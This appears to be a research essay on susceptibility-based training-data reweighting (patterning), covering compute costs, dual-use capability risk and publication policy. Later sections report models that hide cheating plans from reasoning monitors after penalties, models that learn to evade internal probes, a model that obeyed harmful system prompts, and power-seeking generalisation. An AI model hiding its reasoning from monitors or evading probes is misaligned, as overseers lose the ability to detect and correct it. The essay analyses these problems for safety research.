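Patterning is unusual in solving for several targets together. LESS counts only an example's best score, so it may select one that helps with mathematics but harms coding. Patterning would take both effects into account. Joint targets can help. With BETR, choosing data for all ten benchmarks together gave an average score of 62.3, compared with 58.7 when choosing data for the best single benchmark. But BETR achieved this without modelling how the targets interact.

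For general capability, solving for exact changes may even be a disadvantage. Suppose that total weight need not stay fixed, and that each unit of weight added to example P lowers only the mathematics loss, by 2, while each unit added to example Q lowers only the coding loss, by 1. Patterning with equal targets would add twice as much weight to Q as to P. Adding 1 to P and 2 to Q lowers each loss by 2, for a total of 4.

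A simpler rule is to raise each example's weight in proportion to its total benefit. Adding 2 to P's weight and 1 to Q's is a reweighting of the same size, since the squares sum to 5 either way, but it lowers the mathematics loss by 4 and the coding loss by 1, for a total of 5. This rule gives the largest total improvement for a given size of reweighting. Patterning is better if the developer needs particular changes, such as improving one skill without harming another.

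LESS, the BIF and patterning don't account for interactions among training examples. If a dataset contains two copies of a useful text, all three methods rate the second copy as highly as the first.

Scores for individual tokens would add to existing selection methods. Xia and colleagues thought that selecting tokens might work better than selecting whole examples, but found that the gradients required too much computation. The Bayesian influence function provides token scores with almost no extra computation, but when Wang and Murfet reweighted tokens in a small language model, the model's overall loss increased.

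Lee and colleagues emphasise that the BIF is well defined at any point in training. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that it helps to update scores during training, since their method beat influence scores calculated only once. Yu and colleagues also updated their scores during training. Both methods used simpler measurements than the BIF, so developers can already benefit from updating scores without using the BIF.

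The evidence for targeting internal structure is mixed. Kowal and colleagues found that it helped remove data that made models malicious. To improve capabilities, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (*CircuitLens*, 2026) chose reinforcement learning problems by how strongly they engaged a model's reasoning circuits. In a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the 10% of problems with the weakest engagement gave the largest gains over random selection, between 1.6 and 2.9 points on three tests, although the researchers had expected strong engagement to mark the best problems. The useful direction was different in a smaller model, and no selection method stood out on a pool of problems that people had already curated.

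## What would it cost to use these tools on a large training run?

At typical settings, scoring every example in a training set takes more than 100 times as much compute as training on it. This is practical for a small fine-tuning dataset, but not for a pretraining corpus. Developers would have to score a small sample of the corpus and extend the results to the rest, which nobody has tried on a large model.

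### A simple cost model

We made the following estimate ourselves, measuring compute in forward passes. A forward pass runs the network once on one example to get the loss. Training on an example takes about as much compute as three forward passes, because computing the gradient takes about twice as much as the forward pass itself. Scoring an example takes one forward pass for each posterior draw, so with D draws it takes about D/3 times as much compute as training on it once.

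Two other numbers matter. Scoring only a fraction f of the data reduces the cost in proportion. If the observables belong to K separate parts of the network, such as attention heads, each part needs its own sampling run, which multiplies the cost by K:

cost of scoring ÷ cost of one training pass ≈ K × f × D/3

With 400 draws, whole-model observables and every example scored, the ratio is 133. Kreer and colleagues give a similar formula for the BIF, in which running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of draws, examples and model weights.

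When the observables are benchmark losses, K is 1, because the same draws can be used for every benchmark. Wang and colleagues could therefore use fifteen losses for their reward model without taking more draws than they needed for three. Targeting individual attention heads takes much more compute.

The formula leaves out the SGLD steps between draws. The reward model run used 30 steps per draw, each on 16 preference pairs, which adds about 2% to the compute needed for scoring. With fewer than about 1,400 pairs to score, the steps would take more compute than the scoring. The formula also omits the search for good sampler settings, which Kreer and colleagues say can take longer than everything else.

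### Comparison with published experiments

The induction experiment provides the best check on the compute estimate, because Wang and Murfet report how many forward passes it used. Training their 3-million-parameter model took about 15 million, and scoring the tokens took about 7.7 billion. They scored enough data for about 4,000 training steps, with 1,200 draws for each of 16 heads. If training on a sequence takes as much compute as three forward passes, the total for the original 50,000-step run implies a batch of 100 sequences. If so, they scored 400,000 sequences, and the estimate is 400,000 × 1,200 × 16 = 7.68 billion passes.

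The table applies the same arithmetic to the other two patterning experiments. Only the first row rests on a published count of forward passes.

| Experiment | Examples scored | Draws | Parts measured | Forward passes | Cost relative to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit | 400,000 | 1,200 | 16 | 7.7 billion | 500 times |
| Brackets (per model) | 1,024 | 20,000 | 1 | 20 million | 7 times |
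| Reward model | 74,508 | 400 | 1 | 30 million | 133 times |

The factor of 500 for the induction experiment covers scoring only 400,000 sequences, or 8% of the data in the original run. Scoring all 5 million would have taken 6,400 times as much compute as training. Measuring susceptibilities just to study a model takes much less. Wang and Murfet used about 40 million forward passes, or three times the compute of training, to map the structure of one checkpoint.

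The number of draws can vary a lot. In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet found that the sampler easily became unstable with larger steps, so they used very small ones and took 20,000 draws. Scoring 0.5% of the dataset took about seven times as much compute as training the model.

For the reward model, Wang and colleagues report about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200 chips, or about a quarter of a second per pair per draw. If training ran at the same speed per pass, one epoch would take about 15 GPU-hours.

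### Does the cost fall as models grow?

Wang and Murfet argue that their method "scales favorably with model size". Developers who use compute efficiently train larger models on proportionally more data, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much compute to train. Scoring a fixed set of examples takes only ten times as much, because each forward pass uses ten times as much compute. Scoring therefore takes a smaller fraction of training compute as models grow.

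This is correct for a fixed number of examples, but those examples become a shrinking share of the data as the dataset grows. The table extrapolates from the induction experiment to a hypothetical model 1,000 times as large, with 3 billion parameters. It lists compute as a multiple of the compute used to train the small model, and assumes the number of heads measured stays at 16.

| | Small model | Large model, same number scored | Large model, same share scored |
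|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Scoring | 500 | 500,000 | 500,000,000 |
| Scoring ÷ training | 500 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Share of corpus scored | 8% | 0.008% | 8% |

In the favourable case, scoring takes half as much compute as training but provides weights for fewer than one sequence in 10,000. Reweighting only those sequences would hardly affect the model. If the developer needs a weight for every example, scoring compute grows as fast as training compute, so the ratio between them doesn't improve on larger runs.

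Larger models also have more parts, but Wang and Murfet expect the number worth measuring to grow much more slowly than the cost of training. The available figures support this. Pythia-1B has over 300 times as many parameters as their small model but only eight times as many attention heads (128). They also got similar results in the small model after leaving out many of the heads.

Wang and Murfet cite estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) for models with billions of parameters as evidence that measurement is feasible at scale. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports an LLC estimate for Pythia-6.9B that took about 3.5 hours on one H200 GPU. But this produces one number for the whole model. The sampler took 400 steps on batches of 32 sequences and didn't have to score a large dataset at each draw. At the same speed, scoring a million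 sequences with 400 draws would take about 36,000 GPU-hours.

Gordon and colleagues measured susceptibilities for individual tokens in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, using as many as 40 H200 GPUs at once. They didn't log the GPU-hours, so their work shows that the measurement is possible at this size but not how much compute it takes.

### Are the draws any good in large models?

The cost model assumes that a few hundred draws are enough, but a large model might need more, or a different sampler. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) found that in Pythia-1B, SGLD draws at the usual localisation strength moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. With localisation strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws reflected only the penalty that holds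 the weights near their trained values, and the data had no visible effect.

Urdshals and colleagues provide some evidence in the other direction. Over long stretches of training, their LLC estimates rose almost linearly with the precision needed to store a model's weights without raising its loss too much (R² of at least 0.98). However, they chose which checkpoints to include, and both quantities rise during training anyway. They also list sensitivity to the sampler settings as a main limitation.

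Ji and colleagues' second case matters for cost because there may be a much cheaper way to get the same scores. To first order, the local BIF equals the damped classical influence function. When the penalty γ is much larger than the curvature term, the inverse matrix reduces to 1/γ and the BIF becomes

BIF ≈ −(1/γ) ∇φ · ∇ℓ_z

This is gradient similarity times a constant, which takes about three forward passes' worth of compute per example instead of several hundred.

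Wang and colleagues may have been close to this case with their reward model. With their sampler settings (nβ = 300 and γ = 50,000), the penalty outweighs the data in every direction where the second derivative of the average loss is below 50,000/300, or about 167. That probably includes the great majority of directions in a 9-billion-parameter network, although the few remaining ones could still matter a great deal. Computing gradient similarity for the same pairs would show how much the sampling contributed. It would take about 1% of the compute, and if it produced nearly the same data weights, there would be little reason to run the sampler.

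### Ways to cut the cost

Without any shortcuts, scoring a whole corpus with 400 draws takes 133 times as much compute as training on it once. The table shows how much each of several shortcuts would reduce that figure on its own.

| Shortcut | Cost relative to training | Tested with susceptibilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.1% of the corpus | 0.13 | Only in the bracket task, with 0.5% |
| Score only the data for 500 of 15,000 steps | 4.4 | No |
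| Use 100 draws instead of 400 | 33 | Not for reweighting |
| Score with a model a third of the size | 44 | Yes, in one model family |

Only the first brings the cost below that of training. Reducing the number of draws can't do so by itself, because even two draws, the minimum for a covariance, would add 67% to the cost of the run. Kreer and colleagues got interpretable results with 100 to 1,000 draws and suggest that better covariance estimators could reduce the number of forward passes. But cutting the draws from 400 to 100 doubles the sampling error, and with 100 draws a correlation near zero would have a standard error of at least 0.1.

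A developer who scores a thousandth of the corpus still has to weight the rest, and the simplest way is to give every example from the same source the same weight. The susceptibility to a source is the average over its examples, so a sample from each source would be enough to estimate it. With 22 sources, 10,000 sequences from each and 400 draws, scoring takes 88 million forward passes, or about 3% of the training compute for a run on a billion sequences. More sequences wouldn't remove the noise from having only 400 draws, because all the sequences share the same draws. Weighting by source also gives up the method's main attraction, its ability to tell examples within a source apart.

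Extending the results by hand, as Wang and Murfet did in the bracket task, takes very little compute, but it only works when people can see what the extreme examples have in common.

Wang and Murfet expect that an auxiliary model could learn to predict susceptibilities from the text. Running a predictor with 1% of the main model's parameters over the whole corpus would add about 0.3% to the training compute. They haven't tested this, but MATES did something similar with a simpler influence score. Susceptibilities may be harder to predict because the individual scores are noisy.

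A developer could reduce the compute needed for scoring by using a smaller model. Wang and colleagues successfully applied weights from a 9-billion-parameter model to a model three times as large in the same family. But to score every example with less than 10% of the training run's compute, the scoring model would have to be about 1,300 times smaller than the main one. For a 70-billion-parameter model, that means about 50 million parameters, and a model that small may not have learned the skills the developer wants to improve.

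**Intervening at critical periods.** Wang and Murfet suggest reweighting the data only while a structure is forming, then returning to the ordinary data. Lee and colleagues' experiment supports the idea, since extra weight during a single 500-step window was enough to speed up the formation of the induction circuit. But they chose the tokens by type, so they didn't need to score them. A developer would also have to find the right window by measuring at several checkpoints. Wang and Murfet think structure develops on a logarithmic time scale. If so, a developer could measure at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, and a run of a million steps would need only about ten measurements.

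They also hope online adjustment would need less compute overall, but the sample scored in each round would have to be smaller. Ten rounds, each scoring 0.01% of the corpus, would use the same 13% as one round scoring 0.1%.

### What developers can afford now

Reweighting a fine-tuning or preference dataset of up to about 100,000 examples is affordable for a well-funded research group. At an assumed rental price of $5 per GPU-hour, measuring the reward model's susceptibilities would cost about $10,000. The measurement also takes little compute compared with pretraining. If each pair contains about 1,000 tokens, scoring all 74,508 pairs with 400 draws takes as much compute as training on 10 billion tokens, while a model of this size may have been pretrained on several trillion.

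Measuring the scores takes most of the compute, and it happens before the developer chooses a target. Each new target then requires only another retraining, which takes less than 1% as much compute as the measurement. The developer can therefore try dozens of targets and strengths with relatively little extra compute, which helps because the method relies on trial and error to choose them.

Scoring all 26 million of Liu, Zeng and colleagues' curated preference pairs would take about 700,000 GPU-hours at the same GPU time per pair, or $3.5 million at the assumed price. Scoring a 1% sample would take about 7,000 GPU-hours, but the developer would again have to extend the scores to the other 99%.

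One-off patterning requires training twice, which hardly matters in fine-tuning. For the reward model, it meant one extra epoch. For a large pretraining run, it would double the training compute before any scoring began, so it couldn't save compute unless the developer reused the data weights for several models or measured them on a smaller one.

A plan that combines several shortcuts would need less compute. If the scoring model is a tenth of the size of the main one and trains on the same corpus, it uses 10% of the main run's compute. Scoring 0.1% of the corpus with 400 draws adds 1.3%, and a small predictor adds 0.3%. The total is about 12%, so the plan would save compute if the reweighted run matched the ordinary model's performance with at least 12% less training. DoReMi saved much more than that with an overhead of 8%, so the target isn't unreasonable. But the plan depends on data weights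 that transfer to a model ten times as large and on a predictor that nobody has built. No experiment has yet shown any saving from reweighting with susceptibilities.

Other attribution methods can already cover a pretraining corpus. Kreer and colleagues point to TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients and has covered 160 billion tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model. That is 3,200 times the 50 million tokens they give as the BIF's current scale. TrackStar needs up to 87 terabytes of storage for one large web dataset, but it computes each example's gradient once instead of running the model hundreds of times. Susceptibilities would be worth using for pretraining only if they chose data so much better than gradients do that scoring a small sample worked better than covering the whole corpus.

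## Does the possible capability use count against developing or publishing these tools?

The risk that this research will also advance AI capabilities is a weak reason to stop it or to regret what is already public. It is a better reason to be careful with two results that nobody has produced yet: a way to score a whole corpus with little compute, and proof that reweighting saves compute overall.

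### The argument for concern

Someone who wants the research to stop, or to stay private, needs four claims to be true:

1. The tools can find data that lower any chosen loss.
2. They would do this better than existing methods, or with less compute.
3. AI developers would adopt them.
4. The resulting acceleration would do more harm than the tools' safety benefits would do good.

The argument fails if any one of these claims is false. If a reader gives them probabilities of 80%, 15%, 90% and 30%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, the probability that all four are true is about 3%. These numbers are only an illustration, and a 3% chance of a large enough harm could still matter.

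### Can the tools lower any chosen loss?

In principle, these tools can be used to improve capabilities, because the patterning equation accepts any list of losses. Wang and colleagues write that patterning can be read as "influence-based data curation". They also suggest that a target needn't come from a benchmark. To reduce flattery, a developer could compare a dataset with more of it to one with less. The same comparison would work for sound and faulty proofs.

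But choosing a target doesn't guarantee reaching it. Wang and colleagues aimed hardest at code, and accuracy on code barely changed. Pretraining may have more room for improvement, since it usually stops well short of a minimum, and a gain would be most valuable there. Wang and Murfet reweighted the pretraining data of a very small language model, but to change its internal structure, not to lower its loss. Nobody has yet used patterning to try to lower every loss at once, so the claim follows from the equation but hasn't been tested on trained models.

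### Would they beat existing methods?

This claim is the hardest of the four to support. On text, the Bayesian influence function predicted the results of retraining about half as well as EK-FAC did. Scoring each example also takes over a hundred times as much compute as training on it, and much simpler selection methods already save large amounts of compute.

A worried critic could reply that the tools are new and Resolution now has the money to improve them. The unconditional part of its grant is $108 million. At $5 an hour, a tenth of that would buy about 2.2 million GPU-hours, enough to repeat the reward model measurement about a thousand times. That would pay for a thorough search for better samplers and for a small model that predicts susceptibilities from text. Resolution also plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, to automate much of its research with AI, and to raise at least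 ten times as much money if the early work succeeds.

The money also has to cover several other research areas, including game theory and ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Competing methods will also improve in the meantime. Resolution says its GPUs are for small and medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs". For safety reasons, Resolution could develop versions of the measurements that need much less compute, but a company would probably have to find out whether they help in large-scale pretraining.

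### Would developers adopt them?

If the tools worked, companies would probably use them. Murfet said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Embryology of AI* that developers already put great effort into tuning which data they use and in what order. Timaeus found that anyone who can train a model can also sample from its local posterior, so companies would need little new equipment.

The researchers who developed the tools want companies to use them, at least for safety. Timaeus included outreach to the large AI developers in its mission. Resolution hopes that a better understanding of deep learning will change post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant, and says it is keen to collaborate with AI companies. A safety method achieves little if companies ignore it, so the researchers can't easily promote the tools for safety while keeping companies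 from using them to improve capabilities.

Companies that adopt the tools for safety won't necessarily use them to raise benchmark scores, though. An engineer who can get most of the same gain from a simple text classifier has little reason to run a model hundreds of times over the same data. Companies are more likely to want patterning for something other methods don't offer, such as reducing flattery while holding several other behaviours fixed.

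### Would the acceleration outweigh the safety benefit?

The case for the work is that, as Timaeus points out, companies already align models through their training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, they train a model on people's preferences between answers without knowing what structure this will produce inside it.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, gives an example of how this can go wrong. Anthropic accidentally trained Claude 4 without a dataset meant to teach it how to respond to harmful system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). As a result, the model tended to obey such prompts. Anthropic noticed the problem by testing the model's behaviour, and patched it.

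Tests are less likely to catch a model that has learned a simplified version of what its developers wanted. Murfet compares this to Britain's Windrush scandal, in which officials applied a rule about documents so crudely that they deported people whom the state had earlier allowed to settle. In Wang and Murfet's example, an agent trained to fetch cheese that is usually in the corner may learn to go to the corner instead. They argue that the posterior can favour a simpler strategy even when it earns less reward, and that it might favour seeking power in the same way, because gaining resources is useful in many situations.

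If that is right, developers need to know which examples make an unwanted strategy harder to sustain. Removing obvious examples of that strategy may not be enough, because a single pattern can be spread over much of the data. The bracket experiment showed on a very small scale that reweighting the data can change which strategy a model learns. Wang and Murfet describe the applications to alignment as "prospective", so the safety benefit is as unproven as the capability risk.

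More accurate measurements would help with both AI development and safety, but the requirements differ. To speed up AI development, reweighting must save more compute than it uses, and more than competing methods would save. To be useful for safety, the tools only have to be affordable and reveal or change something that other methods can't. Spending $10,000 to learn why a reward model prefers needless refusals could be worthwhile even if no model ever became cheaper to train. Moderate improvements could therefore make the tools useful for safety long before they are useful for pretraining.

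The best reply is that control over what a model learns is valuable in itself. Hoogland compares current training to alchemy and wants it to become more like industrial chemistry, where manufacturers know what to add, how much and when. Any company that trains models would like to have that control. RLHF is a worrying precedent. Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, helped establish it as an alignment technique, and it also helped turn language models into commercial products. Murfet has suggested that work on shaping data could help the AI Security Institute with elicitation, getting a model to show its full abilities. Evaluators need elicitation to find dangerous skills, but a company could use the same methods to get more out of its products.

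Investors already see value in this kind of control. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion in early 2026 while announcing a programme to control what models learn. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, and chief scientist, Tom McGrath, said they hoped this control would eventually save compute. If a model could learn from one example what now takes a hundred, the same data could teach it much more. For now, some of their methods add substantial compute.

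But companies already have cheaper ways to raise benchmark scores, so only the extra gain they would get from the new tools counts against developing or publishing them. Suppose the compute used for the largest training runs grows fourfold each year. A tool that let companies train with 10% less compute than the alternatives require would then bring each level of capability forward by log(1/0.9)/log 4 years, or about four weeks. A tool that halved the compute would bring it forward by six months. The tools studied here haven't yet saved any compute.

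Four weeks would be worth giving up for a reliable way to prevent dangerous generalisation, but not for slightly shorter chatbot answers. The calculation leaves out the commercial effect of more controllable models, which could bring companies more customers and money for the next training run. That effect is hard to estimate, but it is a better reason for concern than faster pretraining. However, almost any alignment method that works could have the same effect, so this concern would count against most of the field and not these tools in particular.

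### What have the researchers said about capability use?

When Timaeus launched in October 2023, it said that progress in singular learning theory could speed up AI capabilities in the medium term, and that it was asking other alignment researchers for advice. It promised to set up formal arrangements for handling the risk by the end of the research project it was then running. It also acknowledged that drawing more scientists into alignment might accelerate capabilities, but argued that many of them would become interested in AI anyway.

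In the comments, a reader asked whether Timaeus would consider not publishing by default, because interpretability might make dangerous systems possible before anyone could control them. Timaeus replied that it did not publish by default. It judged that its current projects posed no significant risk of advancing capabilities, and said it would keep deciding case by case whether to publish.

In its later review of 2024, Timaeus did not mention capability risk or say what had happened to the promised arrangements. Yet it reported scaling its methods to models with billions of parameters and hoped to develop new ways of curating data for RLHF. Wang and Murfet include an appendix on alignment applications but don't discuss whether patterning could accelerate capabilities.

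In June 2026 Resolution adopted a default of publishing openly and quickly, "subject to dual-use review", which is nearly the opposite of the default Timaeus had described. Resolution did not say who carries out the review, what would lead them to hold a result back, or whether a capability gain would count. The Resolution grant announcement a month later covered neither capability use nor publication. Influence methods also raise a concern beyond capabilities, because they can be used for data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. Researchers who develop such attacks call their methods dual-use.

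Researchers at one or both organisations may have considered the risk and decided it was too small to mention, which would be reasonable given the results so far. But outsiders can't check a judgement that nobody has written down, and the reasons to write it down have become stronger as the budget has grown.

Resolution says it works outside the AI companies because it wants to be free to warn loudly if it finds only obstacles to alignment, and because it thinks safety research inside companies has narrowed to too few approaches. Independence also means that it doesn't need to sell a better model, but it doesn't let Resolution control what companies do with published work. Resolution also expects that much of the future money for AI safety could come from the OpenAI Foundation and from donations after Anthropic's stock market listing.

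### Should interpretability guide training at all?

A related dispute concerns methods that use measurements of a model's internals to steer its training. Developers rely on such measurements to check finished models. If they also train on these measurements, the model may learn to score well on them without changing its behaviour.

Goodfire calls its approach *intentional design*. In one method, software breaks a training update into parts that match recognisable concepts, and a language model selects which parts to encourage. If the training data are arithmetic written in pirate speech, part of each update teaches arithmetic and part teaches the model being trained to talk like a pirate. Balsam and McGrath say that deleting the pirate part works badly, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns it in another way. They call such deletion fighting backpropagation, which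 is the procedure that computes the updates, and prefer to change what training rewards.

Their main published example aims to reduce hallucinations. They trained a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect invented facts. They then rewarded the model for answers that the probe did not flag. Critics worry about this kind of reward because of an earlier OpenAI result. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing plans to cheat in its reasoning, cheating fell at first but later returned, with no plan visible in the reasoning.

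Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model to make evasion harder. The model in training could fool the probe only by changing what it wrote, not by rearranging its internal activity. Balsam and McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that they never saw the model learn to fool the probe, and that its benchmark scores hardly changed. They could spot-check the probe against a separate model with web search. When they trained for too long, the model became incoherent before it found a way around the probe. However, much of the improvement came from using the probe to interrupt the model while it was answering, which involves no training. Researchers at FAR.AI have found other setups in which models learn to evade a probe.

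Balsam and McGrath advise against using these methods on frontier models for now, and against using them to make a model less deceptive. Anthropic plans to keep interpretability as a final test of its models, and Balsam and McGrath don't want to spoil that test.

Patterning could cause a milder form of the same problem. Wang and Murfet suggest that a future target might be "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". A model could meet this target by becoming honest, or by handling deception in a way that the chosen measurements miss. Patterning done only once puts little pressure on the model to evade the measurements, because the researcher measures an old model and trains a new one, and the measurements affect the new model only through the data weights. Goodfire's model is similarly affected only through a score from a frozen copy. Adjusting the data repeatedly during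 training would add pressure with each round. Researchers could guard against this by keeping some measurements out of every target and using them only to audit the result.

### What would each publication policy achieve?

The covariance formula, the patterning equation, and the targets and strengths used for the reward model are already public. A competent team could reproduce the method from them, so a change in publication policy would affect only future results.

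Open publication lets outsiders find mistakes, which these tools badly need. Ji and colleagues found that the sampler can produce meaningless draws in a billion-parameter model, and secrecy would prevent this sort of criticism. Open publication would also give every company any large improvement in efficiency as soon as Resolution found it. While the methods require as much compute as they do now, the benefit of scrutiny clearly outweighs that drawback.

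Delaying release would give safety researchers a head start that lasts as long as the delay, or less if someone else has the same idea. Goodfire already holds back some results for commercial and safety reasons. McGrath argues that a group that publishes every step except the last has no way to retreat if the last step turns out to be dangerous. For patterning, the missing steps include a way to predict susceptibilities with little compute and a working online version, so it would make the most sense to delay releasing those. Delaying everything would set research back. Resolution thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and warns that research groups that exchange ideas only every six months would get very few rounds of progress before then.

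Publishing safety targets first would hide very little about the method. Anyone who has Wang and colleagues' matrix of measurements can replace their three-loss target, (2, −1, −2), with (−1, −1, −1) to try to improve all three losses. The policy can hide whether the new target works, which has some value because a proven saving would attract far more interest than an equation. But it would also keep safety researchers from learning how large the risk is. A failed attempt to improve capabilities would be much safer to publish and would help settle that question.

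Restricting the tools would mean sharing software, measurements or trained predictors only with approved researchers. Resolution already expects to need strong security to get access to unreleased models, so it could probably enforce such a rule. Restricting basic software would mostly hinder academics and small nonprofits, because a large company could write its own from the published formulas. Restricting measurements would be only slightly more effective. If researchers released the final data weights for a safety target and kept the susceptibility matrix private, others could train the less biased reward model but couldn't use the matrix to compute weights for a different goal. However, a company could measure its own matrix for the reward model for about $10,000 at the rental price assumed earlier. A predictor that worked across a whole pretraining corpus would be much harder to replace,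 so restricting it could be effective.

The best policy for now is to keep publishing openly and to decide in advance which results would justify a delay. Resolution could name two such results in its dual-use rules: a predictor that scores a full corpus using a few per cent of the training compute, and any experiment in which reweighting reaches the same general performance with less total compute.
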